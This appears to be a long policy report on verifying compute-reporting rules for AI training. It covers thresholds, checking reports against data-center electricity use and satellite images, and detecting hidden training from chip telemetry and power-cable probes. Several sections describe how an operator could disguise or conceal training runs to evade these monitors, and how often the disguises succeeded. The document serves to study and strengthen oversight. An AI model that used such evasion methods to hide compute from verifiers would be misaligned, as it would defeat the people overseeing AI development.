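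If the rule counts only pre-training, as Heim and Koessler recommend, the project is far below 10^26. They add that existing scaling laws describe only pre-training compute, and that a developer would otherwise have to measure again after every small modification. The preamble to the EU's AI Act also counts work "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as synthetic data and fine-tuning. By that count the total is at least 9.2 × 10^25, and the developer crosses 10^26 only if failed runs also count. Whether they should is debatable, because a discarded run added nothing to the model's weights, but the developer may have learned from it how to make the next one work.

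Including experiments would make the biggest difference to how much compute a report shows. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went into experiments rather than final training runs or inference. Edelman and colleagues say that GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5 if only the final training runs are counted, but they think the order would probably be reversed if experiments were counted too.

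A rule that counts the compute used to generate synthetic data would still miss most distillation, because generating the data takes relatively little compute. Generating a token takes about two operations per active weight, compared with six for training on it. A model with 100 billion active weights can therefore generate 10 trillion tokens of training data with 2 × 10^24 operations, 2% of the threshold. Counting the compute used to train the stronger model would catch most distillation, but then almost any small model trained on a frontier model's answers would need a notice.

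The cloud company bills for everything in the table, so it would report 1.82 × 10^26 operations while its customer reported 6 × 10^25, and both figures would be accurate. A supplier can avoid mistaking this difference for misreporting by asking for each line of the table separately. The supplier also has to say whether to add up stages that are months apart, which the 2024 BIS proposal left open.

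### Thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept that training compute is a poor measure of danger. They defend compute thresholds only as a way to decide which models deserve a closer look. A developer whose model exceeded the threshold would notify the regulator and test the model, and the test results would determine which safety measures the developer had to take. They compare this to the US Environmental Protection Agency, which first checks whether a contaminant's concentration is above a set level and carries out a full risk assessment only if it is.

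Their general rule is that a crude measure should trigger only undemanding and reversible duties. A notice meets that standard, since filing one unnecessarily takes a company only an afternoon. They also point out that the alternatives, such as testing a model or counting its users, are possible only once the model exists.

Critics think the measure is too crude even for this. A 2024 paper by Hooker, which Heim and Koessler were partly answering, questioned whether training compute tracks risk and warned that thresholds may quickly become obsolete. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that existing rules rely on developers' self-reported totals, and that no government can independently rule out evasion through distillation or fine-tuning. It also cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 and review it regularly.

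The critics' case has become stronger since 2024. Heim and Koessler said that compute would become a worse guide if pre-training mattered less, but they expected any such change to be gradual, and GPT-5 came out a little over a year later. Kimi K3 is a more serious problem for their argument, because a first filter can flag harmless models but shouldn't miss one of the four best models in the world. A threshold of 10^25 would probably have flagged Kimi K3, so this is an argument more against the 10^26 figure than against thresholds in general.

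The defense also depends on the second step. A regulator can order tests of a model that developers sell in its territory, but a chip supplier that receives a notice from abroad has no right to test anything unless the sales contract provides for it. Without such a provision, the supplier can respond to a worrying compute figure only by asking questions or withholding chips, and withholding chips is the kind of burdensome measure that Heim and Koessler would not base on compute alone.

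### Changing what triggers a report

The simplest fix is to lower the threshold. A cluster of 5,000 H100s would reach 10^25 operations in 58 days, and a cluster of 500 would reach 10^24 in the same time. But Nvidia's output for 2026 would fill about 46,000 clusters of 500 H100s, and no export agency could read that many notices carefully. If Ho's tenfold estimate is right, the threshold would also have to fall by a factor of ten every year to keep covering models of the same capability.

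There is also a case for raising the threshold. Heim and Koessler mention that regulators may find models of a certain size to be harmless, and that cheaper computing brings in more and more small developers. A threshold that rose fivefold a year, in line with the compute used in frontier training runs, would keep the number of reports manageable. A supplier that wants to know who might produce abilities no model has had before should raise the threshold, but one worried about a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, should lower it, because developing that ability costs less each year.

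In principle, a regulator could instead use "effective compute", which multiplies the number of operations by the improvement in efficiency since some starting date. This would track capability better. But a careful estimate of that improvement ranges from twofold to 50-fold a year, so developers and regulators would keep arguing about the multiplier.

Another option is to base the duty on how many chips a company has. Any recipient with more than, say, 5,000 H100s or their equivalent would report on all its model development, whatever the size of each run. This suits a chip supplier, which already knows how many chips it has sold to each buyer. The rule would cover reinforcement learning, distillation and experiments, and would remove most disputes about what counts toward a compute total. It would miss a company that improves a downloaded model on 1,000 chips, unless the limit were as low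 as the 760 or so H100s in the November 2026 rule. It would also have to count rented chips, or a company could stay under the limit by renting.

Periodic compute-use reports could replace notices of individual runs. In the fullest version, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls "compute accounting", a data center keeps a register of everything its chips do and shows that the remaining chip-hours are too few for an undeclared large run. The register has no reporting threshold, so it includes small runs too. But periodic reports would arrive late, and reinforcement learning would be hard to classify in them because much of it consists of a model generating answers, as in inference.

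| Trigger | What it adds | What it still misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower threshold for runs | Models such as Kimi K3 | Small distilled and fine-tuned models |
| Threshold that rises with the frontier | Fewer reports to read | Older abilities that have become cheap |
| Chip holdings | Post-training, distillation and experiments by large buyers | Small buyers, and renters unless the rule counts them |
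| Periodic use reports | All work on the chips, including inference | Runs that end before the report is due |

A supplier could combine the last two and also ask for notices. Recipients above a certain number of chips would file a quarterly report dividing their chip-hours between pre-training, reinforcement learning, generating data, experiments and serving customers. They would also give advance notice of any run above 10^25 operations and name the model it would start from. A company with 5,000 H100s would need at least about two months to reach 10^25, so most recipients would rarely have to give notice. The largest could file a single schedule of runs each quarter.

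## Can a data center's electricity use confirm or contradict a report?

A supplier has only the recipient's word for most of a report, but other parties, such as the utility or a verifier with its own meter, also have figures for electricity use. A site's total consumption can reveal undeclared chips, or a training run too large for the energy it supposedly used. It is a poor guide to how many operations the chips performed, or to whether they were training a model or serving users. A meter that takes a few readings a second might distinguish training from serving, but researchers have so far tested this only on simulated data.

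### Energy accounting for the 58-day run

An H100 can draw 700 watts, which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* compares to the power use of an average American home. The chip is only part of the load, though. Its server also contains ordinary processors, memory and network equipment, and the building needs cooling. If all of this comes to 1.4 kilowatts (kW) per chip, the 50,000-chip cluster draws 70 megawatts (MW), and the 58-day run uses:

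50,000 chips × 1.4 kW × 1,390 hours ≈ 97 million kilowatt-hours, or 97 gigawatt-hours (GWh)

Published figures suggest that 1.4 kW per chip is about right. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses an NVIDIA server datasheet to estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, or 1.3 kW each, excluding the building's cooling. Epoch AI writes that H100 clusters can draw up to about 1.5 kW per chip, including all overheads. Its estimates for training Grok 4, 310 GWh and 246 million H100-hours, imply 1.26 kW per chip, though this is calculated rather than metered. At 1.26 to 1.5 kW per chip, the 58-day run would use 88 to 104 GWh, so the 1.4 kW assumption is probably within about 10% of the true figure for H100s.

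A site's capacity is larger than its average draw because engineers design for peak demand. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for estimating the size of data centers multiplies the servers' power by 1.14 to allow for other computing equipment, then by 1.2 to 1.4 for cooling and the rest of the building. At 1.3 kW per chip, a site for 50,000 H100s would need a capacity of 89 to 104 MW. The run's 70 MW is between two-thirds and four-fifths of that, so a gap of this size between the permits and the electricity bill is not evidence of dishonesty.

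If the chips performed 10^26 operations with 97 GWh, each operation took 3.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). This figure can convert another data center's electricity use into a number of operations only if its chips also ran at the assumed 40% utilization. An estimate from chip-hours depends on utilization in the same way. Energy accounting is therefore a check on how many chips were running and for how long.

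The verifier also has to know what kind of chips the data center uses. Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of power for computing equipment and the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. A Google site in Nebraska has 237 MW and the equivalent of 199,000, according to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*. At those rates, 70 MW would support about 33,000 H100-equivalents at the Huawei site and 59,000 at the Google one. The conversion from electricity to computing power also goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI expects the Omaha site to have 4.5 times as much computing power by the third quarter of 2028, with only 1.7 times as much electricity.

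### Which claims the total can contradict

Suppose a recipient declares 10,000 H100s at a site and the meter shows an average of 70 MW. The declared chips account for about 14 MW. The recipient has to explain the other 56 MW, which may have an innocent cause, such as a factory on the same power line.

A recipient might instead admit to having 50,000 chips but claim they stood idle for two months. Idle chips still use some power, but a site full of them would not use 70 MW. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured an A100, the H100's predecessor, at 63 to 96 watts with no work running, about a quarter or less of what it draws when busy.

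A site's electricity use can also be too low for the run reported. If a recipient reports a run of 10^26 16-bit operations on H100s at a site that used only 20 GWh, that works out to about 0.7 picojoules per operation. An H100 alone uses that much at its peak rate, which would leave nothing for the servers or cooling. Either the run was smaller than reported, the chips or number format were different, or some of the work took place elsewhere. A recipient that no longer had all its chips would have a reason to exaggerate a run.

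Total electricity use is least useful when a site has 50,000 busy chips and the question is what they are doing. Epoch AI finds that training, experiments and inference each take roughly a third of AI's power demand, so 70 MW would be a normal reading for any of them. The number of operations may differ greatly, however. Epoch AI assumes that chips doing inference reach about 10% of their peak rate. At that rate, a site drawing 70 MW for 58 days would have the same electricity bill as one doing training but perform only about 2.5 × 10^25 operations, a quarter of the training total.

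### Utility records and satellite images

To find a site that the recipient hasn't declared, a supplier needs records or images that cover a whole region, because a meter at a declared site measures only that site. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that electricity data should be easier for governments to share than other intelligence because it is less sensitive.

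In utility records, a data center appears as a high load that hardly changes between day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. But *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists other customers with the same pattern: cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges, businesses with a lot of refrigeration, and factories that run around the clock. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of over 10,000 MW.

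Including smaller sites also adds many more candidates. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. An inspectorate could plausibly look into every site above 10 MW, but not every site above 0.1 MW.

Grid records also leave out electricity that a data center generates on site. Aerial photographs of xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis from spring 2025 showed 35 gas turbines, although the permits on offer were for only 15. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that xAI began removing the extra turbines after residents complained, and counts 12 in a satellite image from October 2025. A verifier who relied on the Memphis utility's records would have missed any electricity the turbines produced.

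Epoch AI uses satellite images to look for cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation, which together distinguish a data center from a warehouse. It then estimates the site's power from the number and size of the cooling fans. For one Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two fans each gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Epoch AI's estimates are usually less precise. It expects its estimates of the power supplied for computing to be within a factor of 1.4 about 80% of the time, so if it estimates 70 MW, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 50 to 98 MW. That is precise enough to tell a 10,000-chip site from a 50,000-chip one, but not to detect 10,000 extra chips at a site that has declared 40,000.

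The method can also fail badly. Epoch AI once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside.

Satellite images are more useful for checking dates. In October 2024 the Emirati company Khazna announced a 100 MW data center in Ajman, large enough for the 50,000-chip cluster, and said it would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. In April 2025 it said the steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found unfinished foundations in an image from earlier that month, and found that the steel was only nearing completion in August. The company may have meant something else by "steel structures", and it has since moved the end of the first phase to December 2026. Still, if a recipient had reported a training run there in the summer of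 2025, a free satellite image could have disproved it.

A building's exterior changes little once it is finished. In an August 2026 image of the Huawei site, Epoch AI took colored smears on some of the cooling fans as evidence that the fans were turning, and therefore that the building was in use. Satellites that record heat could provide more evidence, and the company SatVu launched one in March 2026 that can make out features 3.5 meters across. Neither kind of image shows what the chips are computing, and Epoch AI often can't find out which company is using them.

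### Sites too small to find

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites are useful for identifying data centers only above about 10 MW, because sites that large need big cooling towers that look out of place on a small building. At 1 MW, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel. At 0.1 MW, the whole data center fits in a shipping container.

Their evidence for the 10 MW figure is a single image classifier that found every data center above that size in its test sample and missed all four below it. They also warn that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents if an operator is trying to avoid notice, though a site of 100,000 would be difficult to conceal.

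At 1.4 kW per chip, 10 MW can power about 7,000 H100s. They would need more than 13 months for a training run of 10^26 operations, so satellites should be able to find almost any single site that could finish such a run within a year. But the same chips could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about six weeks.

This will get harder as chips become more efficient. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that chips' performance per watt rises about 1.6-fold a year. If that continues, in about four years a cluster will need only 10 MW to complete the 58-day run.

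Public trackers are still far from complete, even for large sites. Epoch AI covers 99 data centers with 15.7 gigawatts of combined power for computing equipment. It estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing power on December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. It says many of the sites it may be missing are below 100 MW, and the 50,000-chip cluster could well be below that size too.

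### How much hidden work a power record leaves possible

Kimpson, Baker and Graham asked how much undeclared work the chips could have done without the total energy looking wrong, assuming the verifier trusts the meter.

How well electricity use can confirm or contradict a report depends on how much the energy per operation can vary. A chip spends most of its working power on switching transistors, so an operation uses more energy if it switches more of them or does so at a higher voltage. In tests on an A100, Kimpson and colleagues found that the length of the numbers mattered most, with 32-bit numbers taking 13.5 times as much energy per operation as 8-bit numbers. The values of the numbers changed the energy by a factor of up to 1.9, because some patterns of digits switch more transistors than others. Where on the chip or in memory the numbers came from made only a 4% difference, though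 this would probably matter more for work that moves a lot of data. The researchers could not vary the voltage on their machine but expect it to add a factor of about 1.5. The operations that used the most energy took 19.5 picojoules, about 25 times as much as those that used the least. An outside meter measures only the combined effect of these factors.

The energy in any period has three parts:

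total energy = declared operations × energy per declared operation + hidden operations × energy per hidden operation + overhead

Overhead is what the chip draws whether or not it is working. The verifier knows the total and the number of declared operations, but has only a range for everything else. Since hidden work always adds energy, the verifier has grounds for suspicion only if the total is higher than the declared work could ever have needed. In the worst case, the declared work took as little energy as possible while the verifier had to allow for the most. The difference is what hidden work could have used:

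hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × spread in energy per declared operation + spread in overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

Hidden work can also use only the chip time that declared work leaves free. This sets a second limit on the amount of hidden work, and the smaller of the two limits applies.

For their main result, Kimpson and colleagues assume the verifier can confirm that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, which narrows its energy use to between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation. A hidden operation uses at least 0.51 picojoules, not counting power the chip would have drawn anyway, and the overhead can vary by 41 watts. They express the result as a share of the chip's capacity, meaning the number of 16-bit operations it could perform in the same period at its peak rate.

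The worst case comes when the declared work takes up 42% of capacity. The spread in its energy cost then leaves room for hidden work of 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51, or about 0.90 of capacity, and the overhead adds 0.26, for a total of 1.16. The second limit, free chip time, gives the same answer of 0.58 × 2, because 58% of the time is free and 8-bit operations run twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The result can be greater than 1 because of that doubling. Declaring more work would leave less chip time free, and declaring less would reduce the uncertainty about energy that can conceal hidden work.

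So a power record alone can't rule out hidden work larger than everything the chip could have done at its declared number format. This is an upper limit, and real workloads may not be able to reach it, because it assumes the least favorable value for every unknown at once. To test how much work could be hidden in practice, Kimpson and colleagues ran pairs of jobs that used the same total energy, one without hidden work and one with it. They hid up to 0.41 of capacity, so the true worst case for their A100 is between 0.41 and 1.16 times capacity.

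At peak, the 50,000-chip cluster could perform about 2.5 × 10^26 16-bit operations in 58 days. If the A100 results applied to it, the fraction that the researchers demonstrated, 0.41 of that total, would be about 10^26 operations, enough for a training run that had to be reported under the 2023 order.

The bound falls if the verifier knows more or can make further assumptions. Each row below keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

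| What the verifier knows or assumes | Hidden work not excluded, as a share of capacity | The same share for 50,000 H100s over 58 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total energy and the declared number format | 1.16 | 2.9 × 10^26 operations |
| What the declared work costs in energy, from running it again | 0.34 | 8.4 × 10^25 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much as a tested part of a language model | 0.071 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
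| The chip was in use throughout, so its overhead varies less | 0.059 | 1.5 × 10^25 |

The large improvement in the second row requires the verifier to know the clock speed at which the operator's chips ran, and no method for finding this is ready to use. Without the clock speed, the figure stays at about 1. The assumption in the third row is reasonable in principle, since anyone hiding a training run wants useful results from it, but the researchers tested only two configurations of a layer from one small language model. The 0.059 is best read as what a power meter might contribute alongside several other checks that don't exist yet. Even then, an operator could still hide a run above the EU's threshold.

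Kimpson and colleagues also give a figure of 0.66 for the case where the verifier has only the meter and the declared format, but the hidden work must also use 16-bit numbers. They think a frontier training run would probably meet this condition, because 8-bit integers aren't suitable for it. That may be too optimistic for newer chips, because the H100, unlike the A100, can also handle 8-bit floating-point numbers, which most frontier training runs now use, according to Epoch AI.

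All of these measurements come from the built-in energy counter on a single model of chip rather than from an outside meter. A meter on a building's power supply would also pick up cooling and losses in power conversion, which would widen the uncertainty. The researchers have no such bound for a whole facility, where thousands of chips share a meter. They also assume that the declared work happened, which a power meter can't confirm.

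### The rhythm of a training run

A meter that takes frequent readings records how power use rises and falls, as well as the total. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, October 2026) tested whether that pattern could reveal a training run.

In most large training runs, all the chips work in sync. They compute at high power, then exchange results at roughly 30% lower power before starting the next step. Each cycle takes about a second. Thousands of chips do this together, so the building's power use rises and falls at the same pace. Inference doesn't produce this pattern, because users' requests arrive and finish at different times.

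The beat isn't perfectly steady, because every step has to wait for the slowest chip, and an overheated processor or a congested network can slow the whole run for seconds to hours. A test that looks for one fixed frequency soon stops detecting it, so Kimpson and colleagues used a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. It divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces, measures the strength of each frequency in each piece, and finds the strongest sequence of frequencies that doesn't change too much from one piece to the next. If that sequence scores above a set level, the detector reports training.

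They tested this on simulated power readings from a data center where one large job accounted for 90% of the AI workload's peak power and several small training jobs for the rest. The large job was training in half of the simulations and inference in the other half. They set the detector so that it wrongly flagged 1% of the five-minute periods without a large training run. It then detected at least 96% of the training runs, even when the beat wandered a lot. A fixed-frequency test detected 98% when the beat was steady but only 23% when it wandered moderately.

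A simple meter will do, but it must take at least two readings a second (2 Hz) and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. It fell to 32% when each reading was averaged over a full second, because that evens out the high and low parts of the cycle. If the meter filters out fast fluctuations first, it needs about 3.4 readings a second. Ordinary utility records can't be used for this because they usually give only totals for every 15 minutes or every hour.

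A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate per period would flag an honest site about three times a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore added a second test that accumulates evidence across periods and raises an alarm only when the total is very unlikely at a site without a large training run. They designed it to wrongly flag no more than 0.1% of honest sites, however long the verifier keeps watching. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, it raised three false alarms.

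### When the operator tries to hide the training

The researchers also simulated operators who know exactly how the detector works and try to defeat it. They tested eight kinds of concealment at various strengths, and in 43 of the 46 cases the detector found at least 95% of the training runs. The strongest concealment hid training in 73% of the five-minute periods, but over a day the second test detected 87% of these runs, half of them within about the first hour. Most of the remaining 13% would have gone undetected however long the verifier watched.

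Concealment also made training less efficient. In a real training run on one A100, the most effective form of concealment needed 93% more compute to reach the same result. Another form needed 267% more, and the second test still caught every simulated run that used it within six hours. On the 50,000-chip cluster, those penalties would lengthen the 58-day run to between 112 and 213 days. The operator would pay for the extra chip time and be exposed to other kinds of checks for longer. But the model in the A100 run had only 30 million weights, and nobody knows whether the penalty would be as large for a frontier model.

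In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated facility power metering as ready only for coarse detection and noted that no published study had measured how often this method would wrongly report training. The October study gives a figure, but for a hypothetical data center. Its model of power use during training is based on published measurements, but the researchers had to devise the inference model themselves and have not compared it with real readings. They plan a test on real training with many chips but don't yet have the equipment.

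Real sites may also produce more false alarms than the simulation, because the detector responds to any regular beat. A company that processes documents in large batches overnight may produce one without training anything, and so may some non-AI computing. Even the A100's power controls cause a slow oscillation. The verifier would have to learn what each site's readings look like when no large training run is under way, and set the detector accordingly.

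A load that swings by many megawatts every second strains the grid, so some data centers may install batteries to smooth it out. A large enough battery would remove the swings from the building's meter readings, but the verifier could still measure them with a second meter between the battery and the chips.

### How much ran, and what kind

The October study concludes that a simple power meter can detect hidden training and make it expensive. The November study, by the same three researchers, concludes that power draw places only a weak limit on hidden computation. These results are compatible because the October study uses second-to-second changes in power draw to identify the kind of computation, while the November study uses only total energy to estimate how much computation ran.

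| Recipient's declaration | What actually happened | Total energy | Beat in the power readings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 chips, training | 50,000 chips, training | Contradicts it: 70 MW instead of 14 | Expected, so no help |
| 50,000 chips, serving users | A 58-day training run | Looks normal | Contradicts it |
| A six-day run of 10^25 operations, then serving users | A 58-day run of 10^26 operations | Looks normal | Contradicts it from about the seventh day |
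| A run of 10^26 operations | The same run, with other work alongside | Only a weak limit | Probably no help |
| A run for one model | A run of the same size for another | Looks normal | Looks normal |

In the third row, the two kinds of evidence also give a rough size for the run. A beat that lasts 58 days at 70 MW suggests about 10^26 operations if the chips are H100s with ordinary utilization. That estimate would be accurate enough to correct an honest mistake, but an operator trying to mislead the verifier could hide a much larger discrepancy, as the November study shows.

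The beat is most useful at a site that has declared no training, because any persistent beat there needs an explanation. Many recipients will have permission to train, or at least to fine-tune smaller models, and the detector can't identify which job a beat comes from. The supplier could ask them for a schedule of their training jobs and compare it with the readings. It would also have to require the meter in the sales contract, with coverage of any generators on the site as well as the grid connection. Otherwise it will probably get only monthly totals, which are enough for the first row of the table but not for the second or third.

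## Can readings from the chips themselves show whether training took place?

A meter on a data center measures thousands of chips at once, so a verifier who sees the repeating pattern of a training run can't tell which job produced it. Readings from individual chips could show which of them were training. Researchers published three studies of such readings in 2026, and their detectors recognized almost all undisguised training. But two of the studies used a single chip, and the third had at most eight working together.

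### Telemetry and current probes

Every modern AI chip contains sensors and counters that measure its power, temperature, memory use and so on. Data centers already collect these readings, known as hardware telemetry, to find faulty or overheating chips. Telemetry costs almost nothing to gather, but it passes through software that the operator controls, so a dishonest operator could send the verifier made-up numbers.

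A verifier can avoid that problem with an off-chip sensor. The studies so far used a current probe, a coil that clamps around a chip's power cable and picks up the current's magnetic field. The operator's software can't alter the probe's readings, but the probe measures only one quantity, and someone has to install it and make sure nobody tampers with it.

Both sources can show whether a chip is doing training or inference, because in training it does more arithmetic per token and updates the model's weights after every batch of data. Neither source exposes the weights, the training data or the code.

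The standard "GPU utilization" counter on NVIDIA chips measures how much of the time the chip was doing anything at all, so it can show 100% while the chip performs only 40% of its peak operations. Estimates of total operations depend on the second percentage, which this counter does not measure.

### Nine counters, once a second

The largest of the three studies is *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026). Rahman and Tajdari read nine counters once a second: power, temperature, two clock speeds, two measures of how busy the chip and its memory were, the amount of memory in use, and data traffic into and out of the chip. Reading these counters does not measurably slow the work. More detailed counters exist, but a debugging tool that reads them makes a job take 13 to 54 times as long, according to an earlier study the paper cites.

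The researchers made 1,404 runs, totaling about 117 chip-hours, on nine models of NVIDIA chip, from a laptop processor to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and scientific computing. They disguised 421 of the training runs.

Their detector is a random forest, a set of 400 decision trees that vote. It calculates 166 statistics from 30 seconds of readings and classifies the work first as AI or not, then as training or inference. The second step uses only how the readings vary over time, not the absolute levels of power and memory use, so the result depends less on the particular chip or model. A simpler test based on the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic would not have been enough, because on one type of H100, 35% of 286 non-training configurations had ratios in the same range as training.

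The detector classified 98.2% of the 30-second windows correctly. It recognized 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else as training. When the researchers left one chip model out of the detector's examples, it still correctly classified at least 99% of the ordinary work on that model. A verifier might therefore not need a new detector for every generation of chips.

Disguised training was harder to detect. A detector that had learned only from ordinary work missed most examples of some kinds of disguise and every example of one kind. Once it had examples of each kind, it caught them all. A real verifier won't have examples of every disguise, so it is more useful to test the detector on a kind it has not seen. In those tests, it averaged 92% across all 20 kinds. The result fell to between 43% and 87% when the researchers designed the disguise with full knowledge of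 how an earlier version of the detector worked.

The 43% is for a light form of fine-tuning that changes only a small share of a model's weights, and the 87% is for fine-tuning the whole model. Training a frontier model from scratch changes all the weights, so the lower figure matters more for detecting someone who is improving a downloaded model. The detector caught at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several chips, though those chips were all in one server. Rahman and Tajdari expect large clusters to be just as recognizable because their chips must exchange so much data, but nobody has tested this.

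### When most jobs are not training

Training made up over 60% of the runs in that study, but it might be 1% of the jobs in a data center that mostly serves users. Suppose a cloud company has 1,000 jobs, 10 of which are training, and the detector classifies each job once. It would flag 98.9% of the training jobs, or about 10, and 3.06% of the other 990, or about 30. Only about a quarter of the 40 flagged jobs would be training.

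| Training jobs in 1,000 | Training jobs caught | Other jobs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| 100 | 99 | 28 | 78% |
| 500 | 495 | 15 | 97% |

Every row uses the same detector. If the 10 training jobs in the first row all used the hardest disguise, the detector would catch about four of them and still wrongly flag 30 other jobs, so only about one flag in eight would be right.

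These rates are for single 30-second windows, and most jobs last much longer. If the mistakes are random, an hour of readings is enough to tell the jobs apart, because the detector would flag about four of the 120 windows for a non-training job and 119 for a training job. But if the mistakes come from a few kinds of job that resemble training the whole time, more readings won't help. Real data centers also run kinds of work that the study didn't include. Rahman and Tajdari mention serving many users at once and processing large amounts of data.

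A second test would help if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. With the same error rates, it would clear all but one of the 30 honest jobs, and more than 90% of the remaining flags would be right. An electric current probe would be a poor second test because it responds to many of the same changes in power as the telemetry. Asking the customer for the job's records would probably be better.

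Whoever runs the detector can also change how confident it must be before it flags a job. A verifier looking for hidden runs would probably accept more false alarms than a cloud company that has to question its own customers.

### A probe on the power cable

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of one NVIDIA H200 and measured the current about 10 million times a second. They made 1,610 five-second recordings, 930 of ordinary work and 680 of disguised training. The recordings of ordinary work covered 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion weights and 25 kinds of non-AI work, including an idle chip.

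Their detector sorted the ordinary recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models it had not learned from. The main sign of training is a brief dip in current when the chip updates the weights, because it is then waiting for its memory. Most of the useful information was in changes slower than 20,000 cycles a second, and accuracy fell only to 95% when the researchers kept one reading in 256. A much cheaper instrument than theirs should therefore be enough, although it would still have to be thousands of times faster than the building meter in the previous section.

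For three of the four disguises, the detector caught at least 99% of the training without having seen that disguise. For the fourth, which again involved light fine-tuning, it caught 48% to 88%, depending on the language model. Gargiulo and Kulp then added a rule that looks for the dip, which raised detection to at least 98%. They designed the rule after studying this disguise, so it may do less well against a new one.

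The disguises also cut training speed by 28% to 69% in tests on four of the language models. The same slowdown would extend the 58-day run to between 81 and 189 days. This is a rough guide at best, because Gargiulo and Kulp measured fine-tuning on one chip.

The probe would be harder to install in a large cluster than in the laboratory. The H200 tested there is a plug-in card with its own power cable. Most large training clusters use a version of these chips that draws power through a circuit board, so there is no cable to clamp. The verifier might instead have to measure the supply to a whole server, which often contains eight chips. Nobody has yet tested a detector on the combined current of several chips.

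### Comparing the work with its declaration

A detector that learned to recognise training from one set of recordings may fail on another. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, built two detectors from Gargiulo and Kulp's data and method and tested them on separate recordings Kimpson had made with the same model of chip. The detector that had learned from disguised training flagged as training every recording of the chip processing users' prompts, which is part of ordinary inference. The other detector flagged only 2.4% of those recordings but missed one hidden training run completely. Kimpson's copies were somewhat less accurate than the originals even on the original data, so the comparison is not quite fair to Gargiulo and Kulp. Still, a verifier could not have known in advance which mistake to expect.

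Kimpson's alternative fits well with a reporting condition because it starts from the recipient's declaration of what a chip will do. The verifier records the chip's current while it does that work, then raises an alarm whenever the current no longer resembles the recordings. The verifier does not need to guess how someone might hide training.

The declared work in the test was generating text, reading prompts and sitting idle. The detector checked a five-second window starting every second, and raised an alarm when it had flagged three of the last five windows. Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, among ordinary inference. The detector found all of them, with a median delay of three seconds. In 47 cases an alarm was already on when the episode began, presumably because of an earlier one, so 141 episodes caused a new alarm. A conventional detector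 also found all 188, but it raised three false alarms in 28 minutes of inference, while Kimpson's raised none.

| | Nine counters (June) | Current probe (September) | Declared-work check (November) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Readings per second | 1 | About 10 million | About 200,000 |
| Hardware | Nine chip models, up to eight chips at once | One H200 | One H200 |
| What a flag means | This is probably training | This is probably training | This is not the declared work |
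| Main result | 98.2% accuracy | 97% accuracy | 188 of 188 hidden episodes |
| Hardest unseen disguise | 43% detected | 48% to 88%, or at least 98% with an added rule | Not tested |

The last row is a reason not to rank Kimpson's method above the others yet. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of windows for each of the five kinds of disguise in the recordings, but the recordings did not include the light fine-tuning that caused the most trouble in the earlier studies. The language model was also very small, with 168 million weights, and the operator in the test did not adapt to the detector. An operator that serves dozens of models to changing numbers of users would have to declare far more kinds of work, and the verifier would need recordings of each.

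An alarm is also weaker evidence of training than it is with the other methods. Kimpson's detector was in alarm almost all the time during undeclared non-AI work, and during a run in which the chip trained a model but discarded every change to its weights. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which inspectors must investigate but which may have an innocent explanation.

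### From one chip to 50,000

Over 8.8 hours of declared work, Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm. That sounds low, but if each chip in the 50,000-chip cluster did the same, the verifier would get:

50,000 chips ÷ 8.8 hours per alarm ≈ 5,700 false alarms an hour, or about 136,000 a day

The true rate could be quite different. The alarm came while the chip was idle, which it was for 8.35 of those hours. The chip spent only about 28 minutes on declared inference, with no false alarms. A common statistical rule is that if nothing happens in a certain number of hours, the hourly rate is probably below three divided by that number. For 28 minutes, the limit is 6.3 alarms an hour per chip, or 315,000 an hour for 50,000 chips. The recordings are too short to show where the rate falls between zero and 315,000.

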